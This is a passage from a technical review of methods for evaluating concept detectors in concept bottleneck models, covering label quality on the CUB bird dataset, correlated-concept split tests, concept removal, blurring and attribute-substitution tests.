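If only 15 pairs had a "present" label, with the same 6 disagreements, agreement among them would fall to 60%. The overall agreement rate doesn't show this because most concepts are absent from most birds, and absences such as a sparrow's lack of a blue crown are easy to agree on.

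The lower figure is more useful to someone training a detector, because a detector learns what a concept looks like from its positive examples. For these 17 attributes, the worker did not confirm the concept in more than four out of ten positive examples. An evaluator should report agreement for each concept, with separate figures for "present" and "absent" labels.

### How well the true concepts identify the species

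Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the concepts predict the species. For each photograph, they gave classifiers only the workers' answers to the 112 concepts, not the photograph itself. The best classifier, a neural network with two layers of 256 units, identified the species in 37.5% of the test photographs, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

The type of classifier made little difference. When Saralajew and colleagues masked the answers that workers had marked as not visible, the neural network still reached 37.5%, a set of decision trees 36.0%, and a linear classifier 32.5%. Using only the definite answers made the results considerably worse because it removed more information than noise.

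The label heads of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez almost always identified the species when given the true class-level versions of these concepts. The concepts have the same names in both experiments, but the class-level labels give each species a fixed code, so Saralajew and colleagues left them out of their test.

Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band" rather than the most that a concept model could legitimately achieve. CBMs and CEMs often exceed 70% on CUB, but results above 37.5% do not necessarily indicate a fault, for two reasons. The workers' answers contain errors, and a detector that identifies the bird's features more accurately would give the classifier better information. The answers are also only yes or no, whereas an image can show that a beak is slightly or strongly curved, and a detector can legitimately express such differences in a soft score.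 The small dataset is a further reason for caution, since about 4,800 training photographs leave only 24 per species from which to learn the pattern of answers.

A model that reaches 70% may therefore be using finer visual evidence about the concepts, cues to the species, or information that bypasses the concept scores. The reference test can't distinguish between these, but it shows how much accuracy is left to explain. It also takes little compute because it needs no image network.

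### How the concepts correlate

The next check is to compute the correlation between every pair of concepts and count the images in which exactly one of the two is present. Only these images can show whether a detector distinguishes the two concepts, so the later tests on separated concepts use them.

The concept names in CUB alone suggest which labels to check. Eleven of the 112 concepts describe yellow colouring: on the wings, upperparts, underparts, back, breast, throat, forehead, nape, belly and crown, and as the bird's primary colour. Some of these overlap by definition, because the belly and breast are part of the underparts.

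Class-level labels make the correlations harder to judge because every photograph of a species gets the same labels, so the dataset has at most 200 different sets of labels. If a yellow belly occurs without yellow underparts in only two species, about 120 photographs separate the two concepts. A detector could label all 120 correctly just by recognising the two species. An evaluator should therefore count the species that separate a pair of concepts as well as the images.

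Correlations can also expose labelling errors. In Shapes3d, a dataset of computer-generated 3D scenes, each object has exactly one colour, size and shape. If a labelling procedure marks an object as both red and blue, at least one label must be wrong, and a program can find every such case without human labels.

### Which concepts a detector can learn

Researchers have known since 2022 that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain, and later work on CUB shows that the problem persists. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a CBM and a CEM on the workers' answers, concept accuracy was about 80%, but the area under the ROC curve was only 64% for the CBM and 67% for the CEM. This area is the chance that a detector scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%. The CBM picked the right species out of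 200 for 58% of the photographs, and the CEM did so for 68%.

Part of this shortfall comes from the labels used for scoring. If a worker overlooked a striped wing, a detector that finds the stripes is marked wrong. An evaluator can separate hard concepts from bad labels by having several people label a small sample independently. If they agree with one another but not with the detector, the concept is hard for the detector. If they disagree among themselves, the labels are unreliable, and a better network won't fix that.

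A general model that answers questions about images offers another rough test. Bader and colleagues asked one, InternVL-2.5-8B, multiple-choice questions about all 28 groups of CUB attributes. It reached 90% accuracy on only 45 of the 312 attributes, even after they tuned its confidence threshold. Those 45 are relatively safe for an evaluator to use. The other 267 may still be learnable, since the model had no special training on birds and some of the labels are wrong.

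Average accuracy can hide a concept that a detector has not learned at all. In a robot task used by Skirzyński and colleagues, the detector did no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees, although it did better on other concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from a simulated expert and a language model, each of which answered about 80% of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's gave only 11%. The difference came from the knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. The expert was right about them 80% of the time, while the language model was at chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sources' answers about knees, the language model's corrections brought the larger improvement.

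The network also affects which concepts are learnable. Saralajew and colleagues trained several networks on class-level concept labels, without task training. Concept accuracy was 95.8% when the network wasn't restricted to patches, 90.4% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, 84.0% with 17 by 17, and 76.2% with 9 by 9. They explain that a small patch can't contain a whole shape or pattern. That is plausible, but a small patch also makes it harder to recognise the species, which would lower accuracy on class-level labels even for concepts that fit into the patch. Repeating the comparison on per-image labels, concept by concept, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

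Learnability depends on the concept, the labels and the network together, so an evaluator should measure it for each concept with the network that the final model will use. When a concept fails, the earlier checks suggest what to do. A concept that is invisible at the current resolution needs larger images, one with unreliable labels needs new labels, and one with very few positive examples needs more data. If none of these is possible, dropping the concept is better than displaying a meaningless score.

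### Labels from vision-language models

Human labels are expensive, so many recent concept models get their labels from a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Debole and colleagues tested three of these concept models against existing human labels on three datasets: Shapes3d, with 42 concepts; CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with 39; and CUB, with 112.

The three models produce labels in different ways. CLIP calculates how similar an image is to a phrase such as "yellow wing". Grounding DINO searches the image for whatever a phrase describes and draws a box around it. LLaVA answers a yes-or-no question about each concept. CLIP gives only a similarity score, so Debole and colleagues used some of the human labels to fit a conversion from score to yes or no for each concept. A developer without labels would not have this advantage.

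The table shows precision and recall, averaged over the concepts. Precision is the share of a model's "present" labels that match the human labels, and recall is the share of the human "present" labels that the model also labels "present".

| Labelling model | Shapes3d: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
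| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

Shapes3d gave the worst results, although its plain coloured blocks make it look like the easiest dataset. Each image has exactly five of the 42 concepts, so random answers would have a precision of about 12%, and LLaVA's was barely higher. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models have learned the colours and shapes but do poorly on artificial images unlike those in their training data.

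The excellent results on CUB need closer examination. Debole and colleagues call the human labels expert annotations, but CUB's came from crowd workers without birding expertise. They used the same 112 concepts as Koh and colleagues, so every photograph of a species presumably has the same labels. Grounding DINO found 90% of the concepts marked as present, whereas in Bader and colleagues' comparison, people looking at the photographs confirmed only 57.5% for 17 of these attributes. Grounding DINO may match the labels so much more often because it is very good at detecting birds' attributes, or because it is using information about the species.

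With LLaVA, this could happen because of how the question was worded. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, gives the wording, which first tells LLaVA the image's class and then asks whether the concept is present. LLaVA could therefore answer a question about a cardinal's crown from general knowledge, without using the image. In CelebA the class is the person's sex, so the question contains what the concept model later has to predict. If LLaVA twice failed to give a usable answer, the concept was recorded as absent, which can turn missing labels into wrong ones.

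Debole and colleagues then trained concept models on the machine-made labels and compared them with a standard CBM trained on human labels. The first number in each cell is the F1 score for the task, and the second measures how well the concept scores match the human labels. For both, 1 is perfect.

| Model and source of labels | Shapes3d: task / concepts | CelebA: task / concepts | CUB: task / concepts |
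|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, human | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Simple baseline, LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo, CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| LF-CBM, CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Task scores were a poor guide to concept quality. On CelebA, the CBM with human labels had by far the best concepts but tied for the lowest task score. On CUB, LF-CBM nearly matched the human-label CBM on the task, although its concept score was 0.25 compared with 0.91 for the CBM. VLG-CBM had much better concepts than LF-CBM but did worse on the task. Across all runs, those with better concepts tended to have higher task scores on Shapes3d and lower task scores on CelebA.

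The concept scores are easier to compare with one another than to interpret on their own. Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve, where guessing would give 0.5, yet most of the models with machine-made labels score well below that. Trained detectors should rarely be so consistently worse than guessing. The scores would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing gives a score close to the concept's frequency. Under either reading, the difference in scores between models with human labels and those with machine-made labels is large in most cases.

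Skirzyński and colleagues studied the same problem using robots they generated from a list of parts, so they knew the true labels. They trained CEMs on identical concepts, once with the true labels and once with labels from CLIP. Task accuracy was 85.8% with the true labels and 84.8% with CLIP's, so a developer who looked only at task accuracy would hardly notice the difference. But when a person with perfect knowledge corrected the concepts, accuracy rose to 87.6% for the model trained on true labels and stayed at 84.8% for the one trained on CLIP's.

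These results do not show how well the best current models would label concepts. CLIP, Grounding DINO and the small version of LLaVA are all old by the standards of late 2026. Debole and colleagues chose them partly because developers of concept models use them and they take little compute to run. A stronger model may make far fewer mistakes, but it will also have learned more about each species, so it can fill in more of what the image does not show. A developer can reduce this risk by not naming the class in the question, allowing "cannot tell" as an answer, and comparing a sample of the labels with labels from people who see only the image. The sample should include individuals that are unusual for their class, such as a bird in juvenile plumage, because their labels will differ depending on whether they are based on the species or the image.

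## Testing on examples where concepts come apart

Checking the labels can show that two concepts nearly always occur together, but not whether a detector has learned both or uses one as a proxy for the other. A detector that uses a proxy loses little accuracy on an ordinary test set, because the test images have the same correlations as the training images.

The penalty is easy to calculate for two concepts, A and B, that each appear in half of the images. Their Pearson correlation is

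$$\rho = \frac{P(A{=}1,\,B{=}1) - \tfrac14}{\tfrac14},$$

so both concepts are present in (1 + ρ)/4 of the images. Both are absent in the same share, which means that they agree in (1 + ρ)/2, the share that a detector with swapped names also gets right. Now take a detector that has learned A perfectly and reports A whenever someone asks about B:

| A | B | Share of images at ρ = 0.9 | Share at ρ = 0 | Answer for B | Correct? |
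|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 47.5% | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | 47.5% | 25% | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | 2.5% | 25% | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | 2.5% | 25% | No | No |

On an ordinary test set where the two concepts have a correlation of 0.9, this detector is right about B 95% of the time, because it is right whenever the concepts agree and wrong whenever they differ. On a test set where the concepts are uncorrelated, it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

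Heidemann and colleagues call the images where the two concepts agree dependent samples, and the images where they differ independent samples. Ordinary accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on these two subsets:

$$\text{acc} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\text{acc}_{\text{dep}} + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\text{acc}_{\text{ind}}.$$

At ρ = 0.9, a detector that loses 20 points on independent samples loses only one point overall. When the correlation is near −1, the detector can instead report the opposite of A, an answer that is right on independent samples and wrong on dependent ones.

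Researchers noticed this problem well before 2020. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, give the example of a "furry" detector that learns "brown" because the furry things in its training photographs are brown. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, report a similar overlap in COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs, where skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29.

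### Splitting the test set pair by pair

The test needs concept labels and a trained detector, but no task labels:

1. Compute the correlation of every pair of concepts in the training labels.
2. For each pair, sort the test images into the four combinations of present and absent, and count the images in each.
3. For each concept in the pair, compute balanced accuracy on the dependent samples and on the independent samples.
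4. Report the difference together with the counts and a confidence interval.
5. Where it is possible to generate images, also test on a set in which the concepts are uncorrelated.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images that contain the concept and the accuracy on images that do not. It is useful here because one of these groups is often much larger than the other among independent samples. Suppose 90 images show yellow underparts without a yellow belly, and 10 show the reverse. A detector that always predicts yellow underparts would have an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. A balanced accuracy well below 50% on independent samples is a stronger warning than one near 50%, because it suggests that the detector is detecting the other concept rather than guessing.

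The counts matter because the concept pairs that most need testing have few independent samples. If a detector gets 15 of 20 images right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. With 150 right out of 200, it runs from about 69% to 80%. The shortage is worse for rare concepts. If two concepts each appear in a share p of images and have correlation ρ, they differ in 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the images, which is 1.8% when p is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. In CUB's test set of 5,794 photographs, that would be about 104 images, about as many as there are of three or four species. With class-level labels, the evaluator should compute the interval by resampling whole species, because 30 photographs of one species are closer to one observation than to 30.

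Singh and colleagues use a related measure that shows which concept depends on which. They take all images that contain skis and divide the average predicted probability of skis when a person is present by the average when no person is. A ratio far above 1 means the ski score depends on the person. The ratio for "person" with and without skis is calculated separately and may be close to 1. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) repeated the work on COCO-Stuff and found similar ratios and mostly the same concept pairs.

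To build an uncorrelated test set, the evaluator decides separately and at random whether each concept appears in each generated image. Skirzyński and colleagues designed their synthetic benchmarks to give this kind of control over concepts and label quality. For real photographs, the evaluator can partly substitute for this by computing a concept's accuracy in each of the four combinations of two concepts being present or absent, then averaging the results. This estimates accuracy on a set where the two concepts are balanced and uncorrelated, but it corrects for only one pair at a time, and its precision depends on the smallest of the four groups.

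### Birds and traffic signs

Heidemann and colleagues trained detectors for the usual 112 bird attributes five times, without species labels, and applied the split to them. They grouped the attribute pairs by correlation and averaged the balanced accuracies in each group. As the correlation approached 1, accuracy on independent samples fell below accuracy on dependent samples. For the most negatively correlated pairs, accuracy was higher on independent samples, as expected from the arithmetic.

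The evidence is much stronger for positive correlations than for negative ones, since the group with correlations above 0.6 contains 119 pairs and the group below −0.6 contains only one. Some risky pairs are also missing from the groups. The 112 attributes form 6,216 pairs, but the groups contain only 5,095, presumably because the other pairs lacked at least one of the four combinations. For example, if every species with a blue forehead also has a blue crown, no image shows a blue forehead without a blue crown, and balanced accuracy on independent samples is undefined.

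Because the labels are class-level, a detector can also pass the test on independent samples by recognising the species. A small gap on CUB therefore rules out only the simplest proxy. Testing on new species is stricter, and Jayaraman and colleagues had already split CUB this way, with 100 species for training and 100 unseen species for testing.

The split test had few usable concept pairs on traffic signs. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has about 50,000 images of 43 types of sign. Heidemann and colleagues defined 43 concepts for it, such as "main colour red" and "symbol bicycle", and gave all images of a type the same labels. Many concepts belong to only one type, so some always appear together, such as the octagonal shape and the word "stop". Of 903 possible pairs, only 18 had all four combinations of present and absent concepts, and only two of those had a correlation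 above 0.6. The results suggested the same trend as on CUB, but with wide confidence intervals.

The digits 1 and 2 were the most correlated pair that could be tested, with a correlation of 0.64. Both appear on the 120 km/h sign, while the 100 sign has only the 1 and the 20 sign only the 2. On independent samples, the detector's performance dropped for the 2 but stayed about the same for the 1, so the 2 looked like the poorly learned concept. But when Heidemann and colleagues erased the digits from an image one at a time, erasing the 1 barely changed the score for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both scores. They suspect that other features of the signs also influenced the scores, an effect that comparing two concepts cannot reveal.

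### Shapes with a controlled correlation

Heidemann and colleagues generated pictures of 3D objects so that they could vary the correlation directly. Each picture contained two to four objects with random sizes, materials and colours. The objects came in six shapes, which were the concepts. In the first experiment, they varied the correlation between the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) from 0 to 1. They kept the other shapes uncorrelated and tested every detector on pictures in which no shapes were correlated.

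Accuracy on the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped above a correlation of about 0.9. With less training data, down to a fifth of the full set, the drop began at lower correlations. The icosphere also took more data to learn than the torus when there was no correlation, so the network seems to have used the torus, the easier shape, as a proxy for the icosphere.

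A correlation of 0.9 is therefore not a safe limit in general. A full dataset had 10,000 pictures, so at that correlation about 500 of them would show exactly one of the two shapes. Halving the data leaves about 250. Having enough of these pictures may matter more for a detector than having a low correlation, and it will need more of them for concepts that are harder to see.

Heidemann and colleagues then examined a detector trained on half the data at a correlation of 0.89. It had not learned the icosphere properly, but its accuracy on a test set with the same correlation did not reveal this. The problem showed up when they compared dependent and independent samples, and in two image-based tests, concept removal and the pointing game.

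In the next experiment, they set the correlation to 1 for each of the 15 possible pairs in turn. The table shows accuracies on uncorrelated pictures for five of the resulting datasets, with the correlated pair in bold.

| Correlated pair | Cube | Sphere | Cylinder | Cone | Torus | Icosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.3% | 82.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | **99.5%** | **43.1%** |
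| Cube and torus | **44.0%** | 99.5% | 77.2% | 99.9% | **100.0%** | 99.3% |
| Cube and sphere | **66.1%** | **78.4%** | 97.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 98.9% | **72.5%** | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | **72.0%** |
| Cone and torus | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% | **67.2%** | **77.5%** | 99.4% |

In the first two rows, the detector learned the torus but not the other shape. In the last three, it did worse on both correlated shapes. It usually still learned the cone or the torus when either was paired with a different shape, but it did worse on both when they were paired with each other.

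In all these outcomes, the two accuracies add up to about the same total. At a correlation of 1, the two concepts have identical labels in every training picture, so nothing in training teaches the detector to answer differently for them. If it always gives the same answer for both, exactly one answer is right in any picture with only one of the two shapes. If it is also right about both whenever the shapes agree, the two accuracies add up to 100% plus the share of test pictures in which they agree. That share is 44% if pictures with two, three and four different shapes are equally common and all combinations are equally likely. The total should therefore be about 144%, and for all 15 pairs it lies between 142.6% and 146.2%. The split between the two accuracies depends on whether the detector learns one shape fully or responds to some mixture of the two.

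This also explains why some accuracies are below 50%. A picture with room for only a few shapes is slightly less likely to contain a cube if it contains a torus, so even the "uncorrelated" test set probably had a slight negative correlation. Anyone who generates such a set should compute the correlations afterwards.

Correlating two shapes can also reduce accuracy on shapes outside the pair, which is harder to anticipate. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy on the cylinder fell to 77.2%, although the cylinder was uncorrelated with both. Linking the torus and icosphere reduced accuracy on the sphere to 82.3%. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that a network normally learns shared features for similar shapes, and that it lacks these features when it never has to learn one of the shapes. An evaluator should therefore also check concepts that resemble a member of a strongly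 correlated pair.

### Separate detectors and heavier weights

Heidemann and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train a separate network for each concept, to limit the damage to other shapes. With the cube and torus correlated, this raised accuracy on the cylinder by 21.1 points, to 98.3%. With the torus and icosphere correlated, it raised accuracy on the sphere by 17.2 points, to 99.5%. Separate networks did not help the correlated pairs, whose labels were still identical. For the cube and sphere, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on one shape and rose by 6.8 on the other.

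Using a separate network for each concept requires many parameters when there are 112 concepts. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 models to test how well they handled new combinations of known concepts. Fully separate networks needed 600% more parameters than their baseline, while a partly shared design needed 16% more. Separation also doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise concepts in real photographs. In a later test by Bader and colleagues, a per-concept bird model recognised only 0.39% of the substituted attributes.

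The other remedy targets the correlated concepts by multiplying the training loss on independent samples. For balanced concepts, a weight of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) would give the dependent and independent samples equal total influence, as if the correlation were zero. This comes to about 16 at a correlation of 0.88 and 32 at 0.94. Heidemann and colleagues tried a range of weights on separately trained detectors and reported these results:

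| Concept and its partner | Correlation | Weight | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.88 | 12 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 55% |
| Cube, with cone | 0.89 | 12 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 41% |
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.94 | 14 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 31% |
| Cube, with cone | 0.94 | 18 | 75.6% | 83.2% | 31% |

Weighting helped in every case, but it removed a smaller share of the errors at the higher correlation. A heavier weight makes the independent samples count for more without adding new ones, and there are only about half as many at a correlation of 0.94 as at 0.88. The weights also appear to be the ones that performed best on the uncorrelated test set, which a developer with real photographs would not have. Choosing the weight on a small set of independent samples could give a smaller improvement.

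Real datasets are also harder because one concept may correlate with many others. A photograph that separates a yellow belly from yellow underparts may also show a yellow breast, so giving that photograph more weight can make the model rely more on the breast as a proxy. Heidemann and colleagues tested only datasets with a single correlated pair and call their results initial.

Singh and colleagues had already found that weighting alone can work less well than changing how the network learns. They split the network's final features into two halves and let only one half learn from images where skis appeared without a person. Both halves learned from all other images. They also used a weight equal to the square root of the ratio between the two counts, which for skis is the square root of 2,209/29, or about 8.7. The finished network uses both halves, so it can still use the person as a clue.

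### Shortcuts that no pair reveals

A detector can predict a concept accurately without detecting the concept itself, even if no other single concept is a good proxy for it. Suppose concept B appears in half of all images. Ten other concepts each appear in 20% of the images that contain B, independently of one another, and never appear without B. Each has a correlation of only 0.33 with B. But a detector that predicts B whenever it detects any of the ten misses B only when all ten are absent, which happens in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the images with B. Its accuracy across all images is about 95%.

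Testing each pair would not clearly expose this detector. When an image contains B but lacks a particular one of the ten concepts, the detector is still right 87% of the time, because one of the other nine is usually present. An evaluator can test for such combinations by fitting a small classifier that predicts each concept's label from all the other labels. If the classifier does well, the important test images are the ones it gets wrong, because the detector has to use other evidence to get those right.

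Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) give a general version of the argument in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They consider s clues from other concepts, each of which appears in at least a share β of images and predicts the target concept with an error of at most α. They then bound the error of a predictor that uses only these clues by

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The second term is the chance that none of the clues appears. It takes this form only if the clues occur independently, so closely related clues, such as ten shades of yellow plumage on one bird, help less than the formula suggests.

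A model can also use the background as a shortcut, for example by predicting webbed feet from the water behind a bird. Evaluators cannot separate the two by splitting images by pairs of labels, because "water" is not on the list of bird attributes. For objects in everyday scenes, they can use UnRel, a set of 1,071 photographs of things outside their usual context, but a specialised concept list will usually need its own set of photographs.

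### What later tests found

Later experiments support the main 2023 finding that detectors need training on varied combinations of concepts. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on pictures of three playing cards, with each card as a concept. They drew the cards at random from the full deck in one version and used only six fixed hands in another, so the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together.

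Concept accuracy was 99.93% for random cards and 99.99% for the fixed hands. But maps of the evidence behind each score showed that detectors trained on random cards mostly used the right card, while those trained on fixed hands usually did not. Two exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two hands. So a detector can sometimes learn a concept properly from class-level labels if the concept appears with different other concepts in different classes.

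Raman and colleagues measured how much a concept's score could differ between two images with the same true label for that concept. The difference shrank as they added more combinations of concepts to the training set, for synthetic shapes and for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. However, training sets with fewer combinations also had fewer images, so some of the effect may come from the amount of data. Even when the shapes in a picture were independent of one another, a concept's score could change when they deliberately altered other parts of the picture, so removing correlations doesn't guarantee that a detector uses the right evidence.

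The correlation at which results start to worsen varies between studies. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with four labelled properties, including sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often positive sentiment coincided with science. They tried to recover these properties from the internal activations of two language models. Simple classifiers fitted to the activations gave steady results up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse, whereas results for the icosphere did not start to worsen until 0.9. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because Mueller and colleagues measured how closely each output followed its concept, while Heidemann and colleagues measured accuracy.

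One of their methods remained steady even as the correlation rose to 1. It learns from the differences between pairs of sentences in which concepts change, which gives it information that single labelled examples lack. But when Mueller and colleagues adjusted the feature that best matched one concept, other concepts often changed too, even though most features responded to only one concept. A detector that passes the split test could have a similar weakness if someone uses its internal features to edit or steer a model.

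In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that the directions representing these two concepts inside a network were nearly the same, and that pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair such as moustaches. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a method that reduced such side effects by making the directions perpendicular after training.

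Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) argue in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* that models should use relationships between concepts, as people do, rather than ignore correlations. When they strengthened the correlation between a handwritten digit's colour and its value, concept and task accuracy improved, and human corrections became more effective. Some newer designs, such as the one in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), explicitly model how concepts depend on one another.

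The disagreement is partly about what a concept score is for. If a branch hides a bird's tail, a model can sensibly guess from the bird's grey wings that the tail is grey, and it will usually be right for the kinds of birds it saw in training. But the guess will be wrong for a bird with an unusual tail, and it will mislead anyone who reads the score as a report of what is visible. For a model designed to use correlations, an evaluator should run the split test separately on images where the concept is clearly visible. A large gap on those images means that the model is overriding visible evidence.

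## Changing the image and locating the evidence

The split test only works where photographs separate the two concepts. Where none do, an evaluator can generate some, or edit an existing photograph and check whether the score changes. The edit can remove the concept, blur the body part it belongs to, or change the concept, for example from a blue crown to a yellow one. Without editing the image, an evaluator can also trace which pixels produced the score.

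### Removing the concept

Let $\hat{c}_j(x)$ be the detector's yes-or-no prediction for concept j on image x, and let $x^{-j}$ be the same image with the concept removed. Heidemann and colleagues define concept removal accuracy as

$$R_j = \frac{\#\{x : c_j = 1,\ \hat{c}_j(x) = 1,\ \hat{c}_j(x^{-j}) = 0\}}{\#\{x : c_j = 1,\ \hat{c}_j(x) = 1\}}.$$

The denominator of removal accuracy is the number of images in which the concept is present and the detector finds it. If a detector finds the icosphere in 200 images and still reports it in 50 of them after the icosphere is removed, the detector's removal accuracy is 75%.

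Heidemann and colleagues erased the bill from one bird photograph to illustrate the problem. The detector still gave high scores to the concepts that the bill was black, that it was shorter than the head and that it had an "all-purpose" shape. Two of the three scores stayed high even when the whole head was gone. One photograph shows only that this can happen. Editing photographs by hand takes too long for a whole test set, so they recommend it mainly for a first look. With computer-generated shapes, a program can render the scene again without an object, so they were able to compute removal accuracy properly. Removal accuracy was one of the measures that showed the icosphere had been poorly learned.

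To pass a detector, an evaluator needs control edits as well as high removal accuracy, because a detector whose scores collapse after any edit would reach 100%. In a picture with a torus and an icosphere, removing the torus should leave the icosphere prediction unchanged. If it doesn't, the detector is probably using the torus as a proxy for the icosphere. In a photograph, the evaluator can erase a patch of the same size somewhere else as the control. Recall matters too, since a detector that finds only the most obvious examples of a concept can have high removal accuracy on those.

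In the bill example, the test shows what the score depends on, but it is hard to say what the correct score would have been. Every bird in the training set has a bill, and the labels have no value for "no bill". With class-level labels, a bird whose bill is out of view is still labeled with a bill length, so training rewards a detector for inferring that length from the rest of the bird.

### Blurring one part of the bird

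Blurring is easier to automate, because CUB gives the positions of 15 body parts. If $s_j(x)$ is the score for concept j and $B(x, m)$ is the image with region m blurred, the drop in the score is

$$\Delta_j(m) = s_j(x) - s_j(B(x, m)).$$

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much a concept's score dropped when they blurred the concept's own part of the bird, a random region of the image, or an unrelated part of the bird. The random region controls for the general effect of damaging an image, and the unrelated part controls for the effect of hiding a piece of the bird. To pass, the score should drop clearly more when the concept's own part is blurred than in either control.

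They applied the test to two models trained on class-level labels, a CEM and a model called the "patch model" here. The patch model used the network whose features each depend on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. It compares every patch with a learned pattern for the concept and takes the highest similarity as the score.

| | Patch model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Image-concept pairs tested | 69,228 | 25,994 |
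| Drop when the concept's own part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Same drop minus the drop for a random region | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Same drop minus the drop for an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Pairs in which the predicted species changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The drops of 0.437 and 0.034 are not directly comparable because the patch model's score is a cosine similarity and the CEM's is a probability. In training, a sigmoid converts the patch model's similarities to probabilities, and on that scale a drop of 0.437 is at most 0.11. The CEM's logit can also change substantially with little effect on a probability close to 1. If the logit falls from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. An evaluator with access to the logits should therefore report the drops in logits as well.

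Comparing each model with its own controls avoids most of this problem. The table implies that a random blur lowered the patch model's scores by about 0.08 and the CEM's by 0.017. Blurring the right part therefore had about five times the effect of a random blur in the patch model and twice the effect in the CEM. Compared with blurring an unrelated part, it had only about 1.5 times the effect in the patch model and 1.1 times in the CEM. The CEM's scores thus fell almost as much for a wrong part as for the right one. Yet the blur changed the CEM's predicted species in almost a fifth of the pairs, and a user would have learned very little from the scores about why.

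The patch model's results also differed greatly between parts. Blurring parts of the head lowered the scores by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered them by only 0.135, so much of the model's apparently good average comes from the head.

Other studies have found similarly unresponsive scores. Saralajew and colleagues cite a masking experiment on CUB by Raman and colleagues, in which the concept accuracy of a CEM and a probabilistic CBM changed by at most 3.5 points whether the mask covered the relevant region or an irrelevant one. They also cite Jeon and colleagues, who deleted the concept's region from images given to CBMs trained without concept labels and found that the scores kept 87% to 90% of their value.

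The type of mask also matters. A blurred yellow belly is still yellow, so blurring may barely affect a detector that correctly uses the belly's colour. Many CUB concepts are colours. For these, evaluators should repeat the test with a mask that also removes the colour. Blurring is better suited to patterns such as stripes.

### Replacing one attribute with another

Substituting one attribute for another solves the problem of the missing bill, because the edited image has a correct answer. If a Blue Jay has a yellow crown, "yellow crown" is present and "blue crown" is absent, whatever the species normally looks like. Bader and colleagues built SUB, a set of 38,400 generated bird images, to test concept models in this way.

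Generating the images was difficult because image generators often fail to draw unusual combinations. When prompted for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, FLUX.1-dev tended to draw an ordinary Blue Jay. Such generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step by predicting what the noise is. Bader and colleagues ran two generations side by side from the same noise. The first prompt was for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, and the second was for just a bird with a yellow crown, which the generator could draw easily. At first they averaged the two noise predictions everywhere, then only where the predictions were similar, and finally not at all. This pulled the first image towards a yellow crown early on but still let it develop into a Blue Jay. They then discarded the second image. For patterns and bill shapes, the second prompt named a species that has the attribute, such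 as a song sparrow for a striped breast.

They selected the images in four steps:

1. They chose 33 species that the generator drew reliably, meaning that an existing bird classifier recognised every one of 20 trial images.
2. They combined these with the 45 attributes that InternVL had recognised reliably, which gave 1,485 pairs of species and attribute.
3. They generated 500 images per pair, had InternVL check for the new attribute, and kept the 50 images in which it was most confident. Pairs with fewer than 50 correct images dropped out, leaving 831.
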